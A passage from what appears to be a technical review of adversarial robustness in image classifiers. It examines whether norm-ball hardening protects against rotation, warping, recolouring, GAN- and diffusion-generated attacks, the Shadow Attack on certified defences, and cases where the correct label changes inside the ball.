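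The best argument for perceptual training here is that it might also protect against visible changes, although it is not designed to. Laidlaw and colleagues found some sign of this with random damage such as blur, fog and digital noise. On ImageNet-100, a measure of the extra errors caused by this damage was 0.37 for self-bounded PAT, 0.41 for l2 training and 0.42 for l∞ training. However, random damage is much milder than a patch designed to fool the model, and their experiments did not include a patch attack.

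## Does norm-ball robustness carry over to moved, warped and recoloured images?

Defenders of small norm balls expect progress there to improve robustness more widely, but Gilmer and colleagues doubted that it would. Researchers can test this by taking a model hardened against small pixel changes and attacking it with rotated, warped or recoloured photographs. The subject is still easy to recognise, but the pixel values lie far outside the ball. Hardened models usually do better than undefended ones. The gain ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points, though in one experiment hardening made a model much worse.

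### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, gave the attacker only three numbers to choose for each picture: an angle θ, a sideways shift δu and a vertical shift δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The rotation could be up to 30° in either direction, and each shift could be up to roughly 10% of the image's size, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. The researchers relied on these limits rather than human judges to keep the images recognizable.

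They compared several ways of searching. One followed the gradient of the loss with respect to the three numbers for 200 steps. Another tried ten random combinations and kept the worst. The most thorough tried every combination of 5 sideways shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 for each picture. The table gives the accuracy after each search.

| Data and training | Unaltered | One random move | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Full grid |
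|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, l∞-hardened | 98.65% | 88.02% | 51.18% | 81.23% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞-hardened | 80.21% | 58.33% | 19.38% | 33.24% | 6.02% |
| ImageNet, normal | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 63.12% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10, hardening raised accuracy under the full grid by about 3 points, but the hardened model still misclassified 94% of images. On MNIST, hardening cut accuracy from 26.02% to 1.20%. Shifts account for most of that drop. The hardened model scored 34.13% against shifts alone, compared with 89.80% for the normal model, while the two did about equally well against rotations alone. The experiments did not include a hardened ImageNet model.

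A tester who used only gradient search would have ranked the hardened MNIST model slightly above the normal one, and the hardened CIFAR-10 model far below it. Grid search reverses both rankings. Mądry and colleagues had found that restarts of PGD inside a norm ball ended at similar losses, but when an image is rotated and shifted, the loss has many low peaks, and a gradient search gets stuck on one of them. Because there are only three numbers to choose, exhaustive search takes little enough computation to use instead.

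The models can fail on rotated images even when no content is lost. Rotation normally leaves black corners and pushes part of the image out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues first added a wide black border to keep all of the image in view. The accuracy of the normal CIFAR-10 model, retrained on bordered images, still fell to 6.55%.

Training on rotations and shifts protects against them far better than training in a norm ball. When Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random moves of each picture, accuracy under the grid attack rose to 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and 52.76% on ImageNet. The ImageNet model lost no accuracy on unaltered photographs (76.14%). Voting over the model's predictions for several randomly moved copies of each input raised the best figures to about 82% and 56%. Combining rotation with small pixel changes reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate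 effects, so the researchers concluded that the two weaknesses are largely independent.

### Smooth warping

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let each pixel move separately. Their attack, stAdv, gives every pixel of the new picture a small arrow (Δu, Δv) pointing to the place in the original from which it takes its value. The arrow usually ends between pixels, so the attack blends the nearest ones. Suppose two neighbouring grey pixels have the values 200 and 120, and the arrow points a quarter of the way from the first to the second. The new value is

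0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 120 = 180

A movement of a quarter of a pixel has changed the value by 20 levels, two and a half times the usual l∞ budget.

The attacker then searches for the set of arrows f that minimizes

L_adv(f) + τ · L_flow(f)

The first term falls as the model scores the attacker's chosen wrong class higher relative to the other classes. The second term, which keeps the picture recognizable, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels' arrows. It is zero when the whole picture slides sideways, because all the arrows are equal, and large when the distortion is ragged. The attack penalizes this unevenness but sets no fixed limit on the size of the distortion. Xiao and colleagues set τ to 0.05 and used a standard gradient-based optimizer.

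As a check on the results, 93 online participants saw an altered photograph beside its original for two seconds and chose which looked more realistic. They picked the altered one 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, stAdv produced the chosen wrong class about 99% of the time. Against PGD-hardened models, its success rate was 49.19% on a small network and 31.6% on a large one. Two pixel-based attacks succeeded 22.8% and 21.4% of the time on the small network, and 14.9% and 13.9% on the large one. These figures suggest that bounded training helps against warping, though less than against the changes it was built for. They are hard to compare with the accuracies above, because forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than causing any error. The description also does not make clear whether the researchers built the warped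 pictures against the hardened models or against undefended versions. If they used undefended versions, an attacker who aimed directly at a hardened model would succeed more often.

### Changing the colours

*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) describes the simplest colour attack. It converts each pixel to a hue (the position on the colour wheel), a saturation (how vivid the colour is) and a value (the brightest of the red, green and blue components). It then shifts every pixel's hue by one amount and every pixel's saturation by another, leaving the value unchanged. For example, moving a red pixel of (200, 40, 40) a third of the way round the wheel turns it into a green pixel of (40, 200, 40). Its red and green components have each changed by 160 levels, twenty times the usual l∞ budget, but its value is still 200.

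The attacker tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts. The hue shift is drawn from the whole colour wheel, and the saturation shift from a range that starts at zero and widens with each try, to favour natural-looking results. Hosseini and Poovendran expect people to keep the same label because people name objects by shape more than by colour, and leaving the value (brightness) channel unchanged preserves most of the shape. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10's ten broad classes, but would be less so for a task such as telling lemons from limes.

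A normally trained network fell from 93.6% to 5.7% accuracy under this attack, and the hardened model from Mądry's group fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. More than 14% of pictures fooled the normal network on the first try. As with rotations, training on the same kind of change was far more effective. A network trained on randomly recoloured pictures was still 69.1% accurate under the attack.

Later attacks use more of the picture's content to choose the colours:

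- cAdv, by Bhattad and colleagues, starts from a neural network already trained to add colour to greyscale pictures. A user can guide such a network with colour hints and a mask that marks where they apply. The attacker adjusts the hints and the mask together until the classifier errs. The greyscale picture fixes the shapes, and the network tends to fill in plausible colours.
- ColorFool treats sky, water, plants and people separately, because people notice odd colours there. It recolours everything else freely and finds its adversarial examples by repeated random trials.
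- *Natural Color Fool* (2022) replaces those free choices with a library of colour distributions, so that each region gets colours that such things have in real photographs. It then refines the result with the gradient of a substitute model, which means that the attacker does not need access to the target.
- *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) follows the gradient for hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, each within a fixed interval, and combines them in one attack.

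Human judges are needed to assess how well recoloured pictures keep their labels, and *SCOOTER* (2025) showed pictures from several colour attacks to participants screened for colour blindness.

### Attacks that the designers did not foresee

Each experiment so far used one attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark that measures how well a defence copes with attacks its designers had not trained it against. The six attacks used were l1 changes, warping, fog, snow, a striped texture called Gabor noise, and changes to the frequencies that the JPEG format stores. The attacker optimizes the fog or snowflakes to cause errors instead of adding them at random.

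Some attacks are stronger than others, so raw accuracies are hard to average. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each model with models trained against the very attack in question. For an attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆,

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σ ATA(A, εₖ)

where Acc is the tested model's accuracy and ATA is the best accuracy that training against A achieved at that size. A model that does as well as the specialists scores 100. The mean over the six attacks is the mUAR.

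On ImageNet-100, l∞ training at different budgets gave these results:

| l∞ budget in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | UAR against l∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Robustness inside and outside the ball both rose up to a budget of 4. From 8 to 16, the l∞ score kept rising while the mUAR fell, so ranking by l∞ score would have placed the model that did worse on average against the other attacks higher. Training in an l2 ball did better, with a best mUAR of 50.7. Even the defended model with the lowest mUAR in the table scored more than twice as high as the undefended one.

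Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in a 2023 revision with the same title. It has 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and its main score is a model's average accuracy under eight of them: warping, JPEG, snow, Gabor noise, wood-grain rings, coloured polygons, blocky pixels, and a "glitch" that shifts colours in horizontal bars. Each attack has its own hidden settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake. PGD searches a norm ball of those settings, with no separate limit on how much the pixels can change. With so many settings, gradient search is much more effective than random search. Accuracy was 74.1% under a random search with 1,000 tries per picture and 7.2% under the gradient search. Engstrom and colleagues found the opposite for attacks with only three settings.

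Four human raters labelled each of a sample of attacked pictures. Their majority answer was right for 91.2%, compared with 95.4% for unaltered ones. Models do far worse:

| Model | Unaltered | PGD, l∞ 4/255 | Warping | Average of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 17.9% | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, l∞-hardened | 54.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 10.0% |
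| ResNet-50, l2-hardened | 56.1% | 34.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, l∞-hardened | 76.8% | 57.1% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, not hardened | 87.3% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, not hardened | 86.1% | 15.3% | 42.6% | 27.7% |

CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, protected a ResNet-50 against warping better than either kind of hardening. ConvNeXt-V2 had no measurable resistance to l∞ changes but beat both hardened ResNets overall, so a model can score fairly well on these attacks without being robust in the norm ball. These models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of hardening.

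DINOv2's first place is tentative. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched from PGD to two of AutoAttack's searches, its score against l∞ changes fell from 15.3% to zero, while the hardened ResNet-50 lost only about 5 points. The eight attacks in the average also use PGD, so a stronger search might lower DINOv2's average too.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l2 training over l∞ training because of results like 13.9% against 10.0%, the average scores of two ResNets over eight attacks. For these two models, the whole difference comes from the JPEG attack, on which the l2 model scored 39.7% and the l∞ model 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the l2 model averaged 10.2% and the l∞ model 10.4%. The earlier benchmark better supports l2 training, since l2 training also did well there against warping, snow and Gabor noise.

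### Where bounded training helps

Comparisons between models of the same design show most clearly that l∞ training helps against attacks that look nothing like pixel noise. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised average accuracy over the eight attacks from 1.6% to 10.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by more than 21 points. A hardened ConvNeXt averaged 22.3% against the attacks, compared with 9.7% for a normally trained one of the same size, and lost less than 8 points on unaltered photographs. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, l∞ training raised the average from 7.4% to 39.8%.

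The gains appear only against attackers who search for the worst case. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied the same eight distortions with random settings, the normal ResNet-50 kept 55.2% accuracy and the l∞-hardened one 40.6%. A designer worried about real snow would therefore prefer the normal model, and would choose the hardened one only if the concern was an attacker placing the snowflakes to cause errors.

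Bounded training also combines well with other methods. Adding PixMix, which blends training pictures with complex patterns, to l∞ training at 8/255 raised the CIFAR-10 average from 41.4% to 47.4% and also improved accuracy on unaltered pictures. Using l∞ training at 4/255 with a dataset a thousand times larger, made by an image generator, raised the average to 51.5%. Perceptual training had a large lead on Laidlaw and colleagues' five attacks but a small one here, with 26.2% on ImageNet-100 against 25.0% for the best l2-trained model.

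There is no good way yet to predict which of these gains a new attack would wipe out. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) points out that when a defence resists one attack, theory offers little guidance on which others it will resist.

### The cost of training on several attacks

To protect a model against more than one kind of change, Kang and colleagues attacked each training picture in two ways and trained on whichever version had the higher loss. Combining l∞ and l2 attacks made little difference. The best mUAR was 50.9, compared with 50.7 for l2 alone, which took half the computation. Combining l∞ changes with warping went much worse. The table gives UAR scores for joint training and for training on each attack separately.

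| Budgets (l∞, warping) | Against l∞: joint | Against l∞: l∞ training | Against warping: joint | Against warping: warp training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 68 | 72 | 63 | 68 |
| 8, 4 | 35 | 83 | 65 | 81 |
| 16, 8 | 69 | 89 | 43 | 91 |

Joint training did worse on both attacks at every pair of budgets, and the loss was far greater at the larger ones.

Tramèr and Boneh had proved that such trade-offs can arise. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) offer an explanation for the trade-off between robustness to pixel noise and robustness to colour changes. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a small budget ε, the worst pixel change raises the loss by about ε times the size of g, so training against it makes g small. A colour change can move the image only in certain directions, and training against it removes the part of g that lies along them. But the model must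 still respond to changes along the direction u that separates one class from another, so the explanation requires g · u to be at least some constant C.

If u has length 1, the shortest g that meets the requirement has length C. Now suppose that u has a component of 0.6 along the colour directions and 0.8 outside them. A model that ignores colour can use only the second component, so its shortest g has length C/0.8 = 1.25C, which makes it 25% more sensitive to the worst small l2 change. The model has to rely more on other features, which pixel noise can disturb. This argument covers only small changes and doesn't show how much sensitivity would increase in a real network. It also assumes that colour carries some information about the label, since otherwise ignoring it would not increase sensitivity.

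On CIFAR-100, Xie and colleagues found that a model trained only on l∞ changes had 25.5% accuracy against them. RAMP, a method for training on several norms, matched that figure but scored 2.9% against a colour attack called ACE. Meta Noise Generator (MNG), which learns what noise to train on, scored 30.3% against ACE but 4.7% against l∞ changes. Kaufmann and colleagues had found MNG strong on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, where it averaged 51.1%, so a good average over many attacks can hide very low accuracy against one of them.

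Xie and colleagues' own defence, TaFD, is designed to avoid the conflict by using separate filters for different kinds of attack. Pixel noise mostly alters fine detail, while colour changes alter broad areas, so the two are easy to separate once a computer has broken the picture into coarse and fine patterns. A small classifier predicts the kind of attack and sends the input to filters trained for it. TaFD scored 13.6% against l∞ changes and 37.4% against ACE, a better balance than either rival. Xie and colleagues report average gains of up to 11.3 points over the strongest competitor in their tests. But TaFD still lost nearly half of the l∞ robustness that a specialist model has. It also learns its categories from known attacks, so although it reduces the trade-off in preparing for several attacks at once, its results don't show that a model can withstand an attack nobody prepared for.

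## Does norm-ball robustness carry over to images made by generative models?

The attacks that rotate, warp or recolour images all start from an existing picture, but an attacker with a generative model can produce new ones. The generative model is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture, so the attacker can search through latent vectors instead of pixels. A slight change to the vector may alter the handwriting of a digit or the angle of a face, which changes many pixels at once. Hardening the target model within a norm ball has shown little benefit against such searches, but few experiments separate the errors caused by the search from those the target model would have made on generated pictures anyway.

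### Searching for a digit that the model misreads

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, made adversarial examples from scratch using a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces pictures while a second network learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The version they used, AC-GAN, also takes a label. Given the label 3 and different latent vectors, the generator g produces threes in different handwriting. An auxiliary classifier c, trained alongside the generator, predicts a picture's label.

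The attacker wants a picture that people label s but that the victim, the model f under attack, labels t. The search goes as follows:

1. Draw a random latent vector z⁰ of m numbers and set z equal to it.
2. Generate the picture g(z, s) and compute the loss L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.
3. Adjust z to lower the loss, and repeat for 100 to 500 steps, depending on the data and the victim.
4. Keep the picture if f now labels it t. Otherwise draw a new z⁰ and start again.

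The three terms of the loss are

L₀ = −log f(t | g(z, s))

L₁ = (1/m) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(s | g(z, s))

L₀ falls from about 3.9 to 0.1 as the victim's probability for the wrong label t rises from 2% to 90%. L₁ keeps z close to its random start. Here ε is how far each latent number can move before L₁ adds to the loss, not a limit on pixel changes. If ε is 0.1, moving a latent number by 0.08 adds nothing, while moving it by 0.25 adds 0.15/m. Song and colleagues included L₁ for variety, because the search might otherwise end at the same picture every time. L₂ is low when the auxiliary classifier still gives the picture its intended label.

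*AT-GAN* (2019) points out that a correct answer from the auxiliary classifier does not guarantee that a picture looks realistic to people. Song and colleagues set λ₂, the weight on the classifier term, to zero in every run on MNIST's handwritten digits and to 100 for their other datasets. In the MNIST runs, only the label supplied to the generator and the closeness to a random start kept the digit in its intended class.

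People therefore had to confirm the labels. Five online workers labelled each picture, or chose "N/A" if it looked illegitimate or fitted no class, and the majority answer stood. In a check on ordinary MNIST digits, the majority gave the right label 99.6% of the time.

A second version of the attack adds pixel noise to the generated picture and searches for the most damaging combination of noise and latent vector. The noise at each pixel cannot exceed a fixed limit, so this version combines a generative attack with a bounded one.

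### Hardened victims

Song and colleagues attacked three hardened models: the MNIST network from Mądry's group, a model for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and one that labels the celebrity faces in CelebA as male or female. The last two columns give the share of generated pictures that fooled the model and that workers gave the intended label.

| Data | Accuracy on original pictures | PGD success rate | Generated | Generated, with noise |
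|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD figures count any error within a small ball, but the generative attack had to cause a particular wrong answer, which is normally harder.

Every picture counted in the last two columns is one the victim model got wrong, because the search keeps drawing new starting points until it fools the model. The 85.2% is the share of those pictures whose label people confirmed, not the share of attempts that worked. It shows that hardening did not prevent the attack. An undefended model might have been fooled after fewer attempts, but these figures don't measure that.

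A transfer test gives a better comparison. Song and colleagues took the pictures that had fooled the MNIST network, kept those with confirmed labels, and tested other models on them. A normally trained ResNet classified 92.7% of them correctly and a hardened one 93.7%. For the pictures with added noise, the figures were 73.8% and 84.9%. Hardening therefore helped noticeably only when the pictures contained the kind of bounded noise it was designed for.

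### Why a certificate does not cover a new picture

Song and colleagues also attacked two MNIST models with certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one by Kolter and Wong. The second had a proven guarantee that a bounded attack with an l∞ budget of 0.1 could succeed on at most 5.8% of pictures. The generative attack made 1,000 pictures of each digit for each model. All of them fooled the model they targeted, and workers confirmed the intended label for 86.6% of those aimed at the first model and 88.8% of those aimed at the second. The confirmation rates were lowest for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%.

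Neither result contradicts a robustness proof. If a model classifies a generated 7 as a 1, the image must lie outside the ball around every correctly classified 7 that has a certificate. The image was not made by perturbing an original, so no perturbation budget applies to it and a proof has no earlier correct classification to extend.

If a model labels a generated picture of a 7 as a 1, a certificate for a new norm ball centred on that picture proves only that the model will keep labelling it a 1 after small changes.

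An attacker could instead use PGD with a larger budget. Song and colleagues raised the budget to 0.31 for the first certified model and 0.2 for the second, which gave success rates of 86.0% and 83.5%. They showed workers one adversarial picture and one real one and asked which was synthetic. Workers picked out the PGD pictures 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the generated ones 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. The generated digits therefore looked more natural than the PGD ones, but they were still fairly easy to spot, since guessing would give 50%.

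Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to high-resolution photographs in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. They used StyleGAN, a generator with separate controls for style and for fine random detail. In pictures of bedrooms, the style controls in different layers set the camera's viewpoint, the furniture and the colours. The attacker adjusts either set of controls a little at a time, following the attacked model's gradient, until that model makes a mistake. The researchers tested the resulting pictures on an ImageNet model with a certified defence called randomized smoothing. The model correctly classified 63.1% of clean pictures, 37.8% of those with altered detail and 21.7% of those with altered style.

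Training on the generated attacks seemed to make the models more robust. Accuracy on attacked pictures rose from zero to 78.4% for indoor and outdoor scenes and to 83.6% for faces. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also rose slightly, whereas training against norm-ball attacks usually lowers it. Poursaeed and colleagues do not state whether they ran the attack again on the retrained models. If they reused pictures made for the old models, the retrained models might do much worse against an attacker who adapts to them.

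### Valid certificates for wrong answers

A system that runs a certifier on every input, and declines to answer when the check fails, faces a different problem. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed the Shadow Attack to make a model give a wrong answer together with a certificate for it. Unlike Song and colleagues, they start from an existing picture x and add a change δ that may be far larger than the certified radius. The attacker maximizes

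L(θ, x + δ) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s Dissim(δ)

The loss L is high when the model gives a wrong answer with a strong certificate, and the penalties keep the picture natural. C grows with the average change in each colour. TV grows with how much the change differs between neighbouring pixels, and Dissim with how much it differs between red, green and blue. Brightening a whole picture by 30 levels leaves TV and Dissim at zero, although 30 is nearly four times the usual l∞ budget of 8. C penalises that change, so the search tends towards smooth patterns of light and shade.

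One of the attacked classifiers used randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has an ordinary network classify each copy, and takes the most common label. The more copies receive the same label, the larger the certified l2 radius. The attacker therefore looks for a single change to the picture that makes the network give the same wrong label to as many as 400 noisy copies. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan a "hook" with a large certified radius.

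On CIFAR-10, the average radius was larger for attacked pictures than for natural ones at all four noise levels (for example, 0.65 against 0.47 at a noise level of 0.5). Ghiasi and colleagues make the general claim that the false certificates are larger on average, but their ImageNet results only partly support it. On ImageNet, the average radius for attacked pictures was slightly larger at the lowest noise level (0.31 against 0.30) but much smaller at the two higher levels (0.38 against 0.61, and 0.64 against 1.04). At the two higher levels, a system that required a large radius would reject many of the attacked pictures.

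Certificates for l∞ changes of up to 8/255 were no safer. On CIFAR-10, two families of models by Zhang and colleagues gave correct, certified answers for about 28% of natural pictures on average, but wrong, certified answers for about 33% of attacked pictures.

Each of these certificates is technically correct, but it doesn't show that the label is right, because the attacker has already moved the picture further than the certified radius. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) adds that publishing certificates can help an attacker, since a certificate gives a distance within which no change will work. An attack that uses this information found the smallest successful changes 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was over 10% smaller.

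### Attacks with diffusion models

Many newer attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a picture, such a model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. An attacker can run these steps backwards, a process called inversion, to turn a photograph into a partly noisy latent from which the model can rebuild it almost exactly. Attacks that use inversion start from an original photograph, but they do not keep the result within any norm ball around it.

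*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DiffAttack, which optimizes this noisy latent. The attacker inverts a photograph through the last 5 of 20 steps of Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, and adjusts the latent 30 times to lower a weighted sum of three terms. The first is low when the rebuilt picture fools a surrogate, a model the attacker can inspect. The second is low when the diffusion model's response to the object's name is spread evenly over the picture instead of concentrated on the object. Chen and colleagues expected that disrupting the diffusion model's recognition would also help fool unseen classifiers. The third term, the anchor, compares the altered latent with an untouched copy and penalizes differences in how much the parts of the picture resemble one another, which roughly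 describes its layout. Using only the last few steps also keeps the layout stable, because earlier steps determine it.

*Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023) presents AdvPP, an attack that draws pictures at random in proportion to the product of two probabilities. The first is high when the victim classifier is likely to assign the attacker's chosen label, and the second is high when the picture resembles the original. If picture A scores 0.01 and 0.8, and picture B scores 0.5 and 0.1, the products are 0.008 and 0.05, so the attack is about six times as likely to draw B. An ordinary squared l2 penalty corresponds to using a bell curve centred on the original for the second probability. AdvPP replaces that curve with a diffusion model fine-tuned on the original. At each step, the diffusion model produces a slightly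 cleaner picture, and the attack shifts it to make the classifier more likely to assign the chosen label.

ACA, by a separate group, also optimizes a latent representation of an existing picture. According to *SCOOTER*, it limits how far the latent can move from its original value, measured in an lp norm. The pixels of the decoded picture can still change by any amount. A small latent change tends to alter visible content, such as the look of an object, instead of adding scattered noise. *SCOOTER* counts ACA as unrestricted because the limit does not apply to the input itself. *SCOOTER*'s formal definition excludes pictures made from scratch, like Song and colleagues', because it requires an original that the model classified correctly. None of the three diffusion attacks that *SCOOTER* tested on people was imperceptible. *SCA* (2024) describes a related attack that adds guidance about the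 picture's meaning to the search.

Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack on four hardened models, using an undefended Inception-v3 network as the surrogate. The models' accuracy under attack ranged from 43.1% to 58.3%. Under PI-FGSM, a bounded attack in the same comparison, it ranged from 42.3% to 62.0%, so the two attacks were about equally effective against these models. Ten undefended models averaged 65.4% on the same DiffAttack images. The hardened models' lower accuracy may not be due to hardening, because three of the four shared the surrogate's design, which makes an attack more likely to transfer. The hardened models also date from 2018 or earlier. Still, the experiment gives no sign that their norm-ball training helped.

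Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that tests of stronger hardened models may be harder to interpret. When they searched for digits that a hardened MNIST model would confidently assign to a chosen class, they got clear drawings of that class, whereas the same search on a normal model gave indistinct shapes. An attack on a hardened model may therefore add features of the wrong class to the image, and combining this search with a simple l2 anchor produced digits with traces of both classes. If people then disagree with the original label, the model has not necessarily made a mistake.

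### Attackers who cannot inspect the model

An attacker without access to the target model's weights can build images on a surrogate model and hope that they transfer, or can query the target and use its outputs to refine the attack. DiffAttack and *IDATA* (2026) take the first approach, the latter with an invertible diffusion process. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, DiffAttack transferred better than every bounded attack for four of six surrogates, but bounded attacks did better for the other two.

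The main drawback of the second approach is the number of queries it needs. In *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, Na, Ji and Kim (2022) gave the attacker only the victim model's final label. Their attack starts with a face that the model already identifies as the target person and moves its latent vector towards that of a different face. The boundary attack does much the same with pixels. Na, Ji and Kim used up to 20,000 queries, which would cost about $20 at the price they quote for one commercial service. They also report fooling the same company's celebrity-recognition service.

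The latent attack's advantage over pixel search was greatest when few queries had been made. In a test on a model that labels faces as male or female, the similarity score between the attacked and source faces after 500 queries was 0.769 for the latent attack and 0.546 for pixel search. After 20,000 queries, pixel search was ahead, 0.886 to 0.828. The comparison favours the latent attack because Na and colleagues compared its output with a reconstruction of the source face rather than the original photograph, which left out any reconstruction error.

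*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) criticizes the method for those rebuilding errors, the small number of latent dimensions it can search, and its dependence on generators that draw only one kind of object, such as faces. The paper's proposed remedy makes up to twice as many dimensions searchable and reduces the flaws that decoding introduces.

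*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) describes an attacker who can see the victim model's scores as well as its label. Earlier diffusion attacks gave the generator either the original class or no class. This attack uses the victim's outputs to choose a different class, which steers each denoising step towards the victim's decision boundary. In one variant, choosing the class takes one extra query per step.

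*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) extends the method from photographs to LiDAR range images, which are grids of distances measured with laser light. Their labels would probably be harder to confirm than those of digits or faces, because most people have never had to interpret a range image.

### Is the search or the generator to blame?

A model may misclassify a generated picture because the attacker searched for an error, because the generator's pictures differ from the model's training data, or because the picture is badly drawn. Accuracy on unattacked pictures from the same generator would help separate these causes. Write E_real for the error rate on real pictures, E_gen for the rate on unattacked generated ones and E_att for the rate on attacked ones. Then

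E_att − E_real = (E_gen − E_real) + (E_att − E_gen)

If the three rates are 2%, 30% and 80%, the generator accounts for 28 percentage points of the rise and the search for 50. Reporting only the first and last rates would attribute all 78 points to the search.

Whether this matters depends on the question. If people can clearly label a picture and the model gets it wrong, the failure is real whatever caused it, and the picture meets Song and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. They link the attack to classifiers' general weakness on data unlike their training data. But a tester who wants to know whether hardening resists a *search* needs the middle figure. Badly drawn pictures are a more serious problem, because the model's answer may not be wrong. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) argue in *AdvDiff* that earlier attacks produced unrealistic pictures, especially GAN-based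 attacks on large datasets such as ImageNet.

Song and colleagues compare attacked pictures with original test pictures, not with unattacked output from their generator. Their transfer test partly makes up for this missing comparison. Undefended MNIST models correctly classified between 92.7% and 95.1% of the noise-free pictures that had fooled the hardened network, so those digits cannot have been generally illegible or strange. The two certified models correctly classified only 77.1% and 84.3% of the same pictures, down from 95.8% and 98.2% on original digits. That drop could come from the attack, or the certified models may simply have more difficulty with unusual handwriting.

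Poursaeed and colleagues have a better baseline for realism. Workers judged 74.7% of unattacked StyleGAN pictures to be real, 74.3% after changes to fine detail, and 70.8% after changes to style, so most of the visible flaws came from the generator. The search also needed several updates on average before the classifier made an error, which suggests that few of the starting pictures were already misclassified. Their test of the certified model is less clear, because they do not state whether the clean pictures were real or generated. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025), which attacks software that detects AI-made images, also compares attacked and unattacked pictures from one generator. The average score for how well a picture matched its prompt was 28.18 with the attack and 28.05 without. This is evidence about picture quality, but it does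 not show how often the detector erred before the attack.

For DiffAttack, the matching baseline would be photographs that the diffusion model had inverted and rebuilt without any attack. Chen and colleagues' main results do not include one, but the effect of rebuilding can be roughly estimated from their figures. All the attacks began with the same photographs and the same inversion, whichever surrogate model guided the search. The other models lost about 25 points of accuracy on average when the surrogate was Inception-v3, and about 66 when it was ConvNeXt. Because both attacks included rebuilding, it probably accounts for no more than about 25 points, so the search probably caused most of the 66-point loss. Rebuilding could still account for much of the 25-point loss.

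Na and colleagues controlled for the effect of rebuilding most directly. They attacked only faces that the victim model labelled the same way before and after rebuilding, so rebuilding alone could not have caused the errors they report. Other researchers could easily apply the same filter, which takes only one extra query per picture.

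## Does the correct label stay the same inside the norm ball?

Researchers who test models on generated pictures have to ask people what each picture shows. Bounded tests reuse the original label instead, so if a change inside the norm ball alters the correct label, a model can fail the test and still resist a less restricted attacker.

### A case on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers and the correct label is the sign of the number. The test points are −0.1 and 0.1, and the budget is 0.3. The ball around −0.1 runs from −0.4 to 0.2, and the ball around 0.1 runs from −0.2 to 0.4. They overlap between −0.2 and 0.2, so a classifier that gives one answer throughout each ball must give the same answer in both, and will be wrong about one of the two test points. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) makes the same argument about overlapping regions in general.

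Here the bounded test ranks a model that is always right below one that ignores its input. A model that always reports the correct sign scores 0%, because an attacker can push either point across zero and the tester still grades against the original label. A model that answers "positive" to everything scores 50%.

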